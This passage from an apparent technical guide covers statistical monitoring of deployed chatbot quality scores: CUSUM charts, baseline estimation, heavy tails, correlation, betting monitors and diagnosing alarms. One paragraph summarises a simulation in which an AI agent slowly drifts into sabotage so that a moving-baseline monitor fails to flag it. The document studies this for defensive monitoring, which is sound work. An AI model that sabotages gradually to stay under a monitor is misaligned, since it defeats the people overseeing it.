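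Each sum then adds the joint log-likelihood ratio from earlier, with the current estimates in place of δ and s². On the alternating scores, the sum for a rise in variance alone starts with a variance estimate of 1.36. By the tenth value the estimate has risen only to 2.02, although the first nine squares average 3.6, because the 22 imaginary observations still outweigh the nine real ones. The sum has reached 4.6 nats by then, compared with 6.4 for the chart that assumed a doubling from the start, because it has to estimate the size of the change from the data.

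The eight sums behave differently when nothing is wrong, particularly those for rises and falls in variance, so comparing them directly would give some sums far more false alarms than others. Parakulum and Li therefore simulate each sum on in-control data and record how often it reaches each level. For a new value, they look up the share p of nonzero in-control values that are lower, and convert it to

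q = −ln(1 − p)

If only one in a thousand of a sum's in-control values exceeds a given level, that level has p = 0.999 and q = 6.9, whichever sum it comes from. The chart raises an alarm when the largest of the eight q's passes a threshold, which Parakulum and Li find by simulation.

While it runs, the chart needs only a few dozen stored numbers and the tables for converting each sum to q. Parakulum and Li acknowledge that preparing these tables is a burden. If an operator charts individual requests and wants a very long ARL0, preparing them is harder than in their tests, because the tables must be accurate for extremely rare values. This requires very long simulations, but only once for each design.

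### Delays in simulation

Parakulum and Li compared the four joint charts on simulated independent normal data with a known baseline. They set each chart to an ARL0 of about 500, changed the distribution after observation 50, and repeated each scenario 10,000 times. If a chart raised an alarm before the change, they discarded the run and simulated another. The average delays include these:

| Change | Eight-sum chart | GLR | Weighted, λ = 0.01 | Weighted, λ = 0.05 | Weighted, λ = 0.2 | Wu |
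|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation up 20% | 83 | 78 | 76 | 90 | 137 | 121 |
| Standard deviation doubles | 9.3 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 14.0 |
| Standard deviation down 20% | 92 | 104 | 77 | 80 | 203 | Not designed for this |
| Standard deviation halves | 31 | 41 | 33 | 21 | 22 | Not designed for this |
| Mean up 0.25 | 101 | 101 | 85 | 99 | 162 | 131 |
| Mean up 1 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
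| Mean up 0.25, standard deviation halves | 29 | 37 | 32 | 20 | 20 | 328 |

The last row shows how badly a chart can perform if it leaves out one direction of change. Wu's chart takes 131 observations to detect the small rise in the mean when the spread stays the same, but 328 when the spread halves. A narrower spread should make the rise easier to detect, and it does on the eight-sum chart, where the delay drops from 101 observations to 29.

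The GLR chart is the fastest of the six at detecting a doubling of the standard deviation. It is slow to detect falls because its variance estimate has a minimum, set to keep it away from zero. In the version tested, the estimate for a change that began 20 observations ago can't go below 0.90, even if those 20 values are identical. Parakulum and Li used the recommended setting that was most favourable for detecting falls, and the GLR chart was still slower than their chart at every size of fall in variance alone.

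The eight-sum chart has a similar weakness for large falls. If the standard deviation drops to 0.3 of its baseline value, the eight-sum chart takes 24 observations to signal, while the weighted chart with λ = 0.2 takes 11. The starting guess for the variance counts as much as 30 observations, which keeps the estimate steady for small changes but makes it slow to follow large ones. After 20 observations at half the baseline standard deviation, the variance estimate in the sum for a fall is still about 0.69, when the true value is 0.25. The weighted chart is the better choice for an operator whose main concern is a stuck grader.

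The weighted chart does well almost everywhere with λ = 0.05. In the published results, it is never more than about a third slower than the eight-sum chart. It is at most 2.5 observations slower when the mean shifts by one standard deviation or more, and it is faster at detecting every fall in variance alone. It also takes only two lines of code and needs no lookup tables. Parakulum and Li argue against the weighted chart because its results depend so much on λ, and they do differ widely at extreme values. When the standard deviation falls by 10%, the delay is 163 observations with λ = 0.01 and 428 with λ = 0.2, compared with 250 for the eight-sum chart. All these results are for an ARL0 of 500, and a value of λ other than 0.05 might be better for an operator who wants far fewer false alarms.

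### What it costs when only the mean moves

Watching for changes in variance uses up part of the allowance for false alarms, so it should slow the detection of changes in the mean. The next table estimates by how much, with an overall ARL0 of about 500 in every column. The first column is a pair of mean charts with k = 0.5. The second adds two variance charts, one designed for a 20% rise in the standard deviation and one for a 20% fall, and raises all the thresholds to compensate. The delays in these two columns come from Siegmund's formula for the mean charts and a similar approximation for the variance charts. Each delay in the second column is for the chart designed to detect that kind of change. The last column is from Parakulum and Li's simulations.

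| Change | Two mean charts | Two mean and two variance charts | Eight-sum chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean up 0.5 | 39 | 48 | 32 |
| Mean up 1 | 10.5 | 12 | 10.7 |
| Mean up 2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Standard deviation up 20% | 120 | 87 | 83 |
| Standard deviation doubles | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| Standard deviation down 20% | About 7,500 | 87 | 92 |
| Standard deviation halves | Over 1 billion | 29 | 31 |

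Adding the two variance charts delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift in the mean by little more than one observation. The added delay grows to nine observations for a shift of half a standard deviation, because k = 0.5 is a poor choice for a shift that small. The eight-sum chart detects this smaller shift faster than the plain mean charts, even though it also monitors the variance, because it adapts to the size of the shift.

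For changes in variance, the four plain CUSUMs do about as well as the eight-sum chart. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because the formulas assume that every sum is at zero when the change comes, whereas in the simulations the sums had been running for a while and often had a head start. That can shorten the delay by around 15% for a small change in spread. Another of the four charts may also raise an alarm before the one designed for the change.

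The case for a sophisticated joint chart is therefore weaker than it seems when joint charts are compared only with each other. Such a chart's main advantage is that it adapts to small shifts in the mean, but an operator can get part of that benefit by choosing a smaller k. Four separate sums are also easier to program and to explain to the engineer who has to respond to an alarm.

### Which sum raised the alarm

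When one of the eight sums passes the threshold, its label gives a first idea of what has changed, such as "mean down, variance up". Parakulum and Li say this built-in diagnosis saves the operator a separate test. They didn't measure how often the label is right, and there is reason to expect mistakes. Three of the eight sums are designed to detect a rise in variance, and they differ only in the value they use for the mean. If the standard deviation doubles, the alarm comes after about nine observations, and the average of nine such values has a standard error of two thirds of a baseline standard deviation. Even if the mean hasn't changed, it will often seem to have moved, and a sum that uses a shifted mean may then pass the threshold first.

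The label is probably more reliable about the variance in this case, because a doubling is large compared with the error in the estimate. A small change takes longer to detect, so there is more data for distinguishing the combinations. The operator can also keep the observations since the last reset and calculate their mean and variance directly, with standard errors.

Diagnosis takes a little more care with four separate charts, because a large shift in the mean also raises the squares and may eventually trigger both a mean chart and the chart for a rise in variance. For a shift of one standard deviation, the mean chart will usually raise an alarm first, after about 12 observations compared with about 30 for the variance chart. If the spread doubles, the variance chart will usually raise an alarm first. Using the variance within each hour avoids most of this overlap.

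If the operator adopts the new behaviour as the baseline after each alarm, the chart can take longer to detect a return to the old behaviour. Suppose someone raises the sampling temperature, the standard deviation of the scores doubles, and a week later someone changes the setting back. The second change halves the standard deviation relative to the new baseline. Each observation then provides 0.32 nats of evidence on average instead of 0.81, so with the same threshold, the chart takes about two and a half times as long to detect the return as the original change.

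Ahad, Davenport and Xie (2022), in *Data-Adaptive Symmetric CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, address this problem for signals that keep switching between states, such as recordings of a person's movements. They add a correction to each step so that the sum climbs equally fast for a change in either direction. In the temperature example, it would rise by about 1.12 per observation for either change, less a small constant that keeps the sum near zero when there is no change. Their method estimates the new distribution from a window of observations after the one it is judging, so every decision must wait until that window is full. An operator who keeps the original baseline doesn't need this correction and can instead set different thresholds for the charts that detect rises and falls.

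## Setting the baseline and threshold on real traffic

The run lengths calculated so far assume that the operator knows the baseline mean and standard deviation exactly, that scores are normal and independent, and that only a fault can change their distribution. Real traffic breaks all of these assumptions. This affects the false alarm rate most, because it depends exponentially on numbers the operator has to estimate.

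### How long the baseline period must be

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a two-sided mean chart has an ARL0 of 469. If the operator estimates the standard deviation 10% too low, every standardised value is 11% too large, and by Siegmund's approximation the ARL0 falls to about 195. If the estimated mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, the ARL0 falls to about 350, because one of the two one-sided charts raises false alarms more than twice as often as planned, and this increase outweighs the decrease on the other chart.

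Errors this large are common. When the mean and standard deviation are estimated from n independent normal values, the mean has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, and the standard deviation has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2n). With 50 values, these errors are 0.14 standard deviations and 10%. In simulations for *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, a chart with 50 baseline values and a target ARL0 of 100 had a more than 20% chance of a true ARL0 below 50. The effect was still substantial with 1,000 values.

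An error in the baseline matters more when the intended ARL0 is longer. The next table uses the earlier chart of hourly averages, with h ≈ 6.5 and an intended average of one false alarm every 90 days. It assumes that the estimated standard deviation is 1.28 standard errors too low. About one baseline in ten will underestimate it by more than that.

| Baseline period | Standard error of the standard deviation | True time between false alarms |
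|---|---|---|
| One week (168 hours) | 5.5% | 40 days |
| Four weeks (672 hours) | 2.7% | 59 days |
| 90 days (2,160 hours) | 1.5% | 71 days |

Four weeks seems a reasonable minimum for hourly averages, and a higher threshold can compensate for the remaining error. Raising h from 6.5 to about 7.0 restores the 90 days in the four-week row, and a shift of one standard deviation takes only about an hour longer to detect.

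Published advice on baseline size varies with the target run length. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 baseline samples for short production runs. With 25 samples, its chart had run lengths of about 24 to 31 against a target of 30, a mild error because the target is so short. Lombard and Hawkins say in *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019) that a chart with estimated parameters needs "many hundreds of readings" before the textbook thresholds apply.

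A self-starting chart needs almost no baseline period. It compares each new value with the mean and standard deviation of all the values before it, then uses Student's t distribution to convert the result to an exactly normal value. If the scores are normal and the operator collects a few new warm-up values after every alarm, the average run length between false alarms (ARL0) exactly equals the textbook value.

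Critics objected that the run length still depends heavily on which warm-up values an operator gets. Lombard and Hawkins replied that each set of warm-up values is used for only one run, so the differences average out. That is true over many runs, but an operator with one alarm per quarter gets only four runs a year. Estimated limits can also make early false alarms more likely even where the average run length goes up, according to *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026).

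A self-starting chart must also detect a change soon or it won't detect it at all, because it keeps updating its baseline with new values. If the mean shifts undetected after 50 values, the next 50 move the estimated mean halfway to the new level. This kind of chart suits a new product with no history better than one with months of logs.

### Two monitors with bad baselines

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) ran a CUSUM on 48 simulated streams, made from 16 diseases and three randomly generated groups of patients. It charted the gap in a risk model's error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. Each point came from a window of 1,200 patients. The baseline was eight windows, and the threshold was six times the standard deviation of the gap across them.

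The monitor detected 40 of the 48 shifts and raised 27 false alarms. All 27 false alarms came from one group of patients, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another, which had the noisiest baseline. That group's baseline standard deviation averaged 0.054, compared with 0.048 in the group with the quietest baseline. The rule therefore gave it a higher threshold (0.33 compared with 0.29), although its shifts were already the hardest to detect. Roy and colleagues conclude that scaling the threshold to the baseline made shifts harder to detect.

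The threshold can explain only part of the problem. A noisier stream needs a higher threshold to keep the same ARL0. The monitor missed the same seven shifts when Roy and colleagues lowered the multiple from six to four. The reference value, k, looks like a bigger problem. It was 0.005, about a tenth of a standard deviation, while the mean of eight independent windows has a standard error of 0.35 standard deviations. The estimated mean is therefore too low by more than k in about 39% of such baselines. The sum then rises steadily even though nothing has changed, and a higher threshold only delays the false alarm.

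A small k therefore requires a long baseline. I suggested earlier that an operator unsure of the shift size should choose a smaller k, but k should still be several times the standard error of the baseline mean.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026) report a similar failure, with more data, in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. They compared their own monitor with others on Llama-Guard-3, a classifier that blocks unsafe conversations. One of the others, which they adapted from a method called ATC, counted how often the classifier's confidence fell below a cut-off. It raised an alarm on all 90 streams that contained no drift.

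The share of low-confidence items was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in the live traffic. Each item provides on average only about 0.0012 nats of evidence for the higher rate, but over a stream of 19,000 items that adds up to about 22 nats. The monitor correctly detected that the rate differed from its baseline, but the baseline was wrong. Sandoval and Topcu drew all 90 streams from the same underlying traffic, so the result is closer to one observation of a bad baseline than to 90 independent ones.

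Recalibration helped in only one of the two settings tested. When the target was a false alarm in at most 5% of streams, a threshold based on the estimated rate alone gave alarms on 87 of the 90 streams. A threshold that allowed for error in the estimate cut this to 8. The main comparison allowed false alarms in 30% of streams, and the adapted monitor gave alarms on all 90 with either kind of threshold.

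The calibration method is still worth copying. Sandoval and Topcu estimate the baseline rate from 2,000 items and calculate the range of true rates that could have produced it. They set the equivalent of k at the 99th percentile of that range, then simulate 4,000 streams from plausible baselines to choose the threshold. Calibrated this way, their own monitor raised false alarms on 14 of the 90 streams, within the 30% they had allowed. For ATC's count, 2,000 items would put k at about 7.35%, barely above the live rate of 7.3%. That small gap may explain why the outcome depended so much on the threshold.

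### Scores that are not normal

Quality scores often have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so extreme values are more common. For example, if scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, a grader that fails to read an answer and returns 0 produces a score eight standard deviations below the mean.

A mean chart is fairly robust to non-normal data because it adds up the values themselves, and a sum of many independent values is roughly normal even if the values are not. A variance chart adds up their squares, so extreme values count for much more. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, is a common model for heavy-tailed data. On the earlier variance chart with an ARL0 of 500, a single value beyond 3.4 standard deviations sets off an alarm. Such a value occurs about once in 1,480 observations in normal data but about once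 in 140 in the heavy-tailed data, so the true ARL0 is below 140. On the mean chart with h = 5, a single value must be beyond 5.5 standard deviations to set off an alarm on its own, which happens about once in 1,160 observations in the heavy-tailed data.

Grouping by hour removes the alarms caused by single values, but the heavy tails still add noise. With the heavy-tailed scores, the variance estimated from 1,000 requests has a standard error of 8.9% instead of 4.5%. The earlier bug, which raised the variance by 7%, therefore shifts each hourly estimate by 0.8 standard errors instead of 1.6. By the logarithmic rule, the variance chart's delay rises from about six and a half hours to about 24, which removes most of its advantage over the mean chart's 27 hours.

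Chatterjee and Qiu (2009), in *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits*, found that with skewed, heavy-tailed or multi-peaked data, the true ARL0 could be far shorter or far longer than the nominal one. The remedy is to set h from the baseline data instead of a formula:

1. Standardise the baseline values.
2. Draw values from them at random, with replacement, and feed them to the chart until it raises an alarm. Record the run length.
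3. Repeat this a few thousand times and average the run lengths.
4. Raise or lower h until the average equals the ARL0 you want.

Chatterjee and Qiu vary the threshold according to how long ago the sum was last at zero. They also smooth the baseline distribution before drawing from it. Smoothing helps a little with the main weakness of resampling, which is that it can't produce values more extreme than those in the baseline. A variance chart depends on such extreme values, so it needs a longer baseline than a mean chart.

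The four steps assume that the baseline matches the true distribution exactly. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* adds an outer loop to allow for estimation error. It draws a resample of the same size from the baseline and calculates the threshold that would be chosen from the resample alone. It then calculates the threshold that a chart built on the resample would need if the real baseline were the true distribution. The shortfall is the amount by which the first threshold falls below the second. After many repetitions, the method adds the 90th percentile of the shortfall to the original threshold. The true ARL0 should then be at least the target in nine cases out of ten. With exponentially distributed data, thresholds based on the normal distribution failed this standard, while resampled ones did well, particularly with 500 baseline values. The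 adjustment slowed detection only slightly.

An operator can also choose a statistic that extreme values affect less, such as Hawkins's square root or a rank, which is a value's position among the earlier ones. Lombard and Hawkins note that charts based on ranks have the same ARL0 whatever the distribution and need no baseline estimates.

### Repeated users, conversations and daily cycles

Resampling individual values destroys their order, so the resulting threshold is right only if the values are independent, which scores from the same conversation usually aren't. Suppose the average conversation contains five answers and any two of their scores have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of an hourly average is then 2.2 times what it would be if the scores were independent (1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2). An operator who calculates the standard deviation of the hourly average from the spread of individual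 scores will get a figure a third too low. As a result, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, false alarms will come about every 38 hours instead of every 20 days.

The simplest fix is to estimate the standard deviation from past hourly averages, which already reflect any correlation between answers from the same user or conversation. To monitor the variance within each hour, the operator can similarly take the logarithm of each hour's variance, standardise it with the baseline mean and standard deviation of those logarithms rather than the theoretical standard error, and run an ordinary CUSUM on the result. Grading only one answer per user or conversation is better still. If the budget covers 1,000 of 10,000 answers, choosing them from 1,000 different conversations requires no extra grading.

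It is a bad idea to take the baseline from the conversation being monitored. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried to detect changes inside long dialogues, but quality began to decline at the first turn, before a reference period could be collected. The dialogues meant to show normal behaviour also deteriorated. For one metric, no threshold kept false alarms to 5% in most configurations. It would be fairer to compare the tenth answer in a conversation with the tenth answers in earlier conversations.

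Hourly averages can also be correlated. If consecutive averages have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of ρ with each additional hour between them, the variance of a long sum is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be if they were independent. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a correlation of 0.2 cuts the ARL0 from 469 to roughly 100, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it to roughly 20.

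The two main ways to deal with this are to model the correlation, by predicting each value from the previous one and charting the prediction error, or to space the samples far enough apart that the correlation hardly matters. With ρ = 0.5, values four hours apart have a correlation of only 0.06. Modelling keeps a third of the information that independent hourly values would provide, and sampling every fourth hour keeps about a quarter. Modelling therefore detects drift somewhat faster, but spacing is simpler and doesn't fail if the model of the correlation is wrong.

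Either way, the detector loses some of its apparent sensitivity, which came from ignoring the correlation in the data. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) monitored traffic through network devices and found that a detector that assumed independence produced substantially inflated statistics. Correcting for the correlation made small changes harder to detect.

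Daily cycles are a more predictable form of dependence. A cycle that lifts the average by one standard deviation at its peak adds about 2.6 to the upward sum every day, more than half of a threshold of 5, even without noise or a fault. Subtracting the usual value for the time of day corrects for this. The usual value can be an average for each hour of the day, calculated separately for weekdays and weekends, or it can come from a smooth curve. Either is better than a separate average for each of the 168 hours of the week, because a four-week baseline has only four values for each of those hours, which gives each average a standard error of half a standard deviation.

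The cycle itself can change. *Bagel* (2026) tracked the average number of tokens generated per five-minute interval over a week of requests for code on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It used the first day for calibration and found three changes in the remaining six days. Two involved both the level and the daily pattern, while the third involved mainly the daily pattern and took longer to detect. These are changes in demand rather than quality, but a chart of quality scores would have to handle the same traffic.

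### Adjusting for what users ask

Suppose a chatbot scores an average of 6 on homework questions and 8 on cooking questions, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. When term starts, the share of homework questions rises from 30% to 60%, and the overall mean falls from 7.4 to 6.8. At 1,000 requests an hour, that is a drop of about 14 standard deviations of the hourly average, although the chatbot answers both kinds of question as well as before.

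To prevent this alarm, the operator can subtract the usual score for each type of prompt and chart the residual, whose mean is zero before and after the change in traffic. Subtracting also reduces the standard deviation from 1.36 to 1, because it removes the difference between the two types. Each answer then provides 84% more information about a real fall in quality, so the delay in detecting it is almost halved. If some types of prompt also have more variable scores, the operator should divide each residual by the standard deviation for its type. Otherwise a change in the mix of prompts will set off the variance chart.

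When there are more than a few characteristics to adjust for, the operator can use a regression model to predict the expected score. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* tested a CUSUM of regression residuals and found that thresholds set by resampling worked about as well as they did without the regression. The operator has to resample whole records, keeping each score with its characteristics, because the regression is also estimated from data.

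The operator should adjust only for things that the system doesn't affect. If a bug makes answers too short and the operator adjusts for answer length, the expected score falls along with the real one and the chart doesn't show the fault. The topic of a user's first message is safe to adjust for, but the topic of the fifth may not be, because users respond to the answers they get. The operator should chart the mix of topics separately, because adjusting for topic removes its effect from the quality charts.

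### How false alarms add up across charts

Say the operator monitors 20 topics and runs four CUSUMs on each, for rises and falls in the mean and in the variance. Each of the 80 charts has an ARL0 (average time to a false alarm) of 4,320 hours, or 180 days. Together they raise a false alarm every 4,320/80 = 54 hours on average, or about three a week.

To get back to one false alarm every 90 days for the whole set, each chart needs an ARL0 of 80 × 2,160 = 172,800 hours. For a mean chart with k = 0.5, that means raising h from 6.5 to about 10.2. Compared with a single pair of charts, the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from about 13 hours to about 21. The extra delay is worth accepting if faults tend to affect one topic, but not if they usually affect all topics at once.

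Adding the rates this way gives the exact average number of alarms. But if all the charts share a grader, a random disturbance in the grader sets off several of them at once, so the operator has fewer separate incidents to investigate than there are alarms.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends that teams with many monitors limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than the number of false alarms. A team that finds ten real problems a month can tolerate one false alarm among them. But if a system rarely fails, most of its alarms will be false, so limiting their number makes more sense.

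### Fixed and moving baselines

Even a perfectly estimated baseline goes out of date. An operator can keep it fixed or recalculate it from a moving window such as the last 30 days.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared a fixed baseline with a moving one in a simulation. Five AI agents asked each other questions and stored the answers, and the correct answers to some questions changed over time. The monitor reduced the group's behaviour to one number and used Shewhart limits at two and three standard deviations. With a baseline fixed early in the run, the number drifted outside the limits and stayed there because the agents were learning as intended. With a moving baseline of the last 200 steps, it mostly stayed within the limits.

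Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving useless replies. When it switched within 10 steps, the moving chart signalled clearly. When it took 800 steps to reach the same rate of useless replies, the limits moved with its behaviour and the chart rarely signalled, although the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed lower. They prove that a slow enough saboteur can evade any moving baseline of this kind, up to some limit on the damage. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow sabotage.

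The same arithmetic applies to a CUSUM. If quality falls steadily, a baseline averaged over the last 30 days differs from the current value by about 15 days' worth of decline. With k = 0.5, the sum has no upward trend unless that gap exceeds half a standard deviation. The hourly average could therefore fall by a thirtieth of a standard deviation a day, or 12 standard deviations a year, and only random variation would set off an alarm.

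For most products, the dilemma is milder than Helm and colleagues' conjecture suggests, because the operator knows about many legitimate changes. The operator can keep the baseline fixed and replace it only after a deliberate decision, such as approving a new model version. The operator can also run a moving baseline to catch sudden faults, as long as the fixed one stays in place to catch slow decline.

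### Monitors that place bets

A newer family of monitors guarantees the false alarm rate without assuming a normal distribution. Imagine a gambler who bets that scores have fallen. Scores run from 0 to 1 and the baseline mean is 0.7. The gambler starts with one unit, and each score x multiplies this wealth by

1 + λ × (0.7 − x)

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 3, a score of 0.6 multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a score of 0.8 multiplies it by 0.7. As long as the mean is still 0.7, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money whatever the shape of the distribution. Large wealth is therefore evidence of a fall.

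Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turned this into a method for detecting changes. A new gambler with one unit starts at every observation, since the change could begin at any time, and the monitor tracks either the richest gambler or the total wealth of all of them. Following the richest one gives

W = max(1, previous W) × (1 + λ × (0.7 − x))

with an alarm when W reaches A. The logarithm of W follows essentially Page's rule, with the logarithm of the multiplier in place of the log-likelihood ratio. As with likelihood ratios, the ARL0 is at least A, because each observation adds only one unit of expected wealth.

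The betting monitor's drawback is a longer detection delay. Suppose the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mean falls from 0.7 to 0.6. A likelihood chart gains 0.5 nats per observation. The bet gains only about 0.23, because with λ above 3.33 it would lose more than the whole stake on a score of 1. For a guaranteed ARL0 of 1,000, the betting monitor takes about 30 observations to detect the drop, while a one-sided mean chart with a tuned threshold takes between 10 and 11. About half of the difference comes from the smaller gain per observation, and much of the rest comes from using a guaranteed threshold instead of a tuned one.

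Other bets add less delay. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that betting monitors come close to the shortest possible delay in some settings where the type of distribution is known. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives versions for normal data with unknown variance and for sequences in which each outcome depends on the one before.

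The same idea works for a variance chart, where it helps most. The gambler bets that the average squared distance from 0.7 has risen above its baseline of 0.01, and the multiplier is 1 + λ × ((x − 0.7)² − 0.01). With λ = 50, the chart gains about 0.46 nats per observation when the standard deviation doubles. This is less than the likelihood chart's 0.81, but the guarantee holds even when the data have heavy tails.

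The ARL0 guarantee requires the true baseline average, which the operator has to estimate, and a wrong estimate can break the guarantee. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use the average of a calibration set instead and prove that the guarantee holds in the limit as the set grows. In their experiments, 30 examples were enough. Their proof also assumes independent observations, so conversations and daily cycles need the same treatment as before.

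Their monitor doesn't need a fixed score, because the gambler may change the bet after every observation. One version asks a language model to suggest what might have changed and then bets on that suggestion. They tested the monitor on clinical notes that an AI system drafted at a San Francisco hospital, before and after a known model update. All the versions that learned what to bet on detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed score.

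*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) uses betting to limit the probability of any false alarm over the whole deployment, which is a stronger guarantee. The system it monitors answers each question with a set of possible answers and fails when the set omits the right one. The bet is that failures exceed a certified allowance. In simulations on exam questions with a 5% limit, the monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and raised none in 222 runs with a harmless change or no change.

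This approach also avoids part of the dilemma over baselines, because it tests whether the failure rate is above an agreed level, not whether anything has changed. But the allowance has to cover the estimation error. In one of Dubey and Huo's experiments, with 100 calibration questions and a target failure rate of 10%, the certified allowance was 17.5%, and the monitor is not designed to detect failure rates below that. The monitor also needs the correct answer to every question it bets on, which few chatbot operators have.

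## What to do when the chart raises an alarm

After an alarm, the operator has to find out when the change began, what kind of change it is and what caused it. The date is a sensible place to start, because the operator can compare it with the log of software releases, the provider's announcements and the school calendar.

### When the change began

The simplest estimate of the date is the last time the CUSUM stood at zero. Emura and Ho (2016) trace this rule to Page's 1954 paper and note that it also works for charts of failure rates. Here is a downward chart of standardised hourly averages, with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

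| Hour | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly average (z) | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| CUSUM for a fall | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Evidence for a change starting here (nats) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The alarm comes at 18:00. The sum was last at zero at 11:00, so we estimate that the change began with the 12:00 average.

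The last row shows how uncertain this date is. If the n values since a given hour add up to S, the best-fitting shift is S/n, and the evidence for it is S²/(2n). The hour with the most evidence is the maximum likelihood estimate, which Pignatiello and Samuel recommend over the last zero. Both methods give 12:00 here. But the data are only about four times as probable if the shift began at 12:00 as if it began at 10:00 or 14:00, so the operator should check every release from that morning and early afternoon.

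Wu (2004), in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure*, simulated the error of the last-zero rule. With k = 0.5 and a shift of one standard deviation, the estimated date was wrong by about three observations on average, and was too early about as much as too late. With k = 0.25 and a shift of half a standard deviation, the average error was 10 to 12 observations.

A small k also makes the estimate too early when the shift is large. With k = 0.25 and a shift of one standard deviation, the estimate was about six observations too early on average. The sum falls slowly when k is small, so it is often still above zero when the change occurs, and its last zero came some time before. An operator who has chosen a small k to detect small shifts should use the maximum likelihood date.

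*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) gives a method for calculating a 95% confidence set, which is a list of possible dates for the change that should include the true one 95% of the time. For a shift of one standard deviation between known distributions, the alarm came 13 to 14 observations after the change, and the set contained about 12 dates. For a shift of half a standard deviation, it contained about 46. With hourly averages, that means searching about half a day of releases for the larger shift and two days for the smaller one.

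The 95% applies only if the alarm came after a real change. Saha and Ramdas prove that no method can remove this condition for a chart that sometimes raises false alarms, because at a false alarm there is no change to date. In one of their simulations, the change came at observation 500. The sets included it in 96% of the runs in which the alarm came later, but in only 57% when the runs with an earlier, false alarm were also counted.

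### What kind of change it is

The chart that raised the alarm gives a first idea of what changed, as do the labels on the eight-sum chart. But a mean chart can also raise an alarm because the spread has grown, and the values that triggered it are a poor guide to whether the mean or the spread changed.

In the example, the seven averages from 12:00 onwards have a mean of −1.3. Ignoring its sign, this mean always equals k plus the final sum divided by the number of values (0.5 + 5.6/7), so it is larger than k after every alarm, including false alarms and alarms caused by a wider spread. It also tends to exaggerate real shifts, because the chart stops when the values happen to be far from the baseline.

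The operator therefore needs data that did not contribute to the alarm, such as the next 12 hourly values. Their average has a standard error of 0.29. It should be close to zero if the alarm was false and close to −1 if the mean has fallen by one standard deviation. If only the spread has doubled, the average should still be near zero, with twice the standard error, but the variance of the 12 values should be around 4 instead of 1.

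Instead of waiting, an operator who grades only a tenth of the answers can grade another 1,000 from each of the seven suspect hours. At the price Li gives for a strong grader, this would cost about $11. The new grades show whether the first sample was unlucky, but anything unusual about those hours, such as an odd mix of users, would affect them too.

### Whether the model or its users changed

The next step is to split the scores from before and after the estimated date by model version, region, hardware and type of prompt. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the average has fallen by 0.08 points over seven hours, with 1,000 graded answers an hour. If one type of hardware serves 10% of requests and its scores have fallen by 0.8 points, it accounts for the whole fall. The average of its 700 answers has a standard error of about 0.04, so the fall is clear. If the faulty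 machines serve all topics equally, a split by topic would show a drop of about 0.08 in every topic.

With 40 segments to compare, about two will differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction works well here because, unlike in endless monitoring, the number of comparisons is fixed. For 40 segments, it requires a difference of about 3.2 standard errors.

A change in what users ask can explain part of a fall in the average score. In the earlier example, homework questions rose from 30% to 60% of requests, which lowered the average from 7.4 to 6.8 with no fault in the chatbot. If both kinds of answer had also got 0.2 points worse, the average would have fallen to 6.6. The mix of questions would explain 0.6 points of that fall, and the remaining 0.2 would need another explanation.

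The operator should then send the fixed prompts again and have the grader re-score some stored answers from the baseline period. Together, the results narrow down the cause of a change in live scores:

| Scores on fixed prompts | New scores for old answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | The users, or a fault that the prompts don't cover |
| Different | Same as before | The system |
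| Different | Different | The grader, and possibly the system too |

If the split already suggests that certain servers are at fault, the prompts should go directly to them. In the example, normal routing would send only about one prompt in ten to the faulty hardware, so the average would barely move. Anthropic's investigations, described later, show how hard it can be to find a fault that affects only some servers.

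### Checking a rented model through its token probabilities

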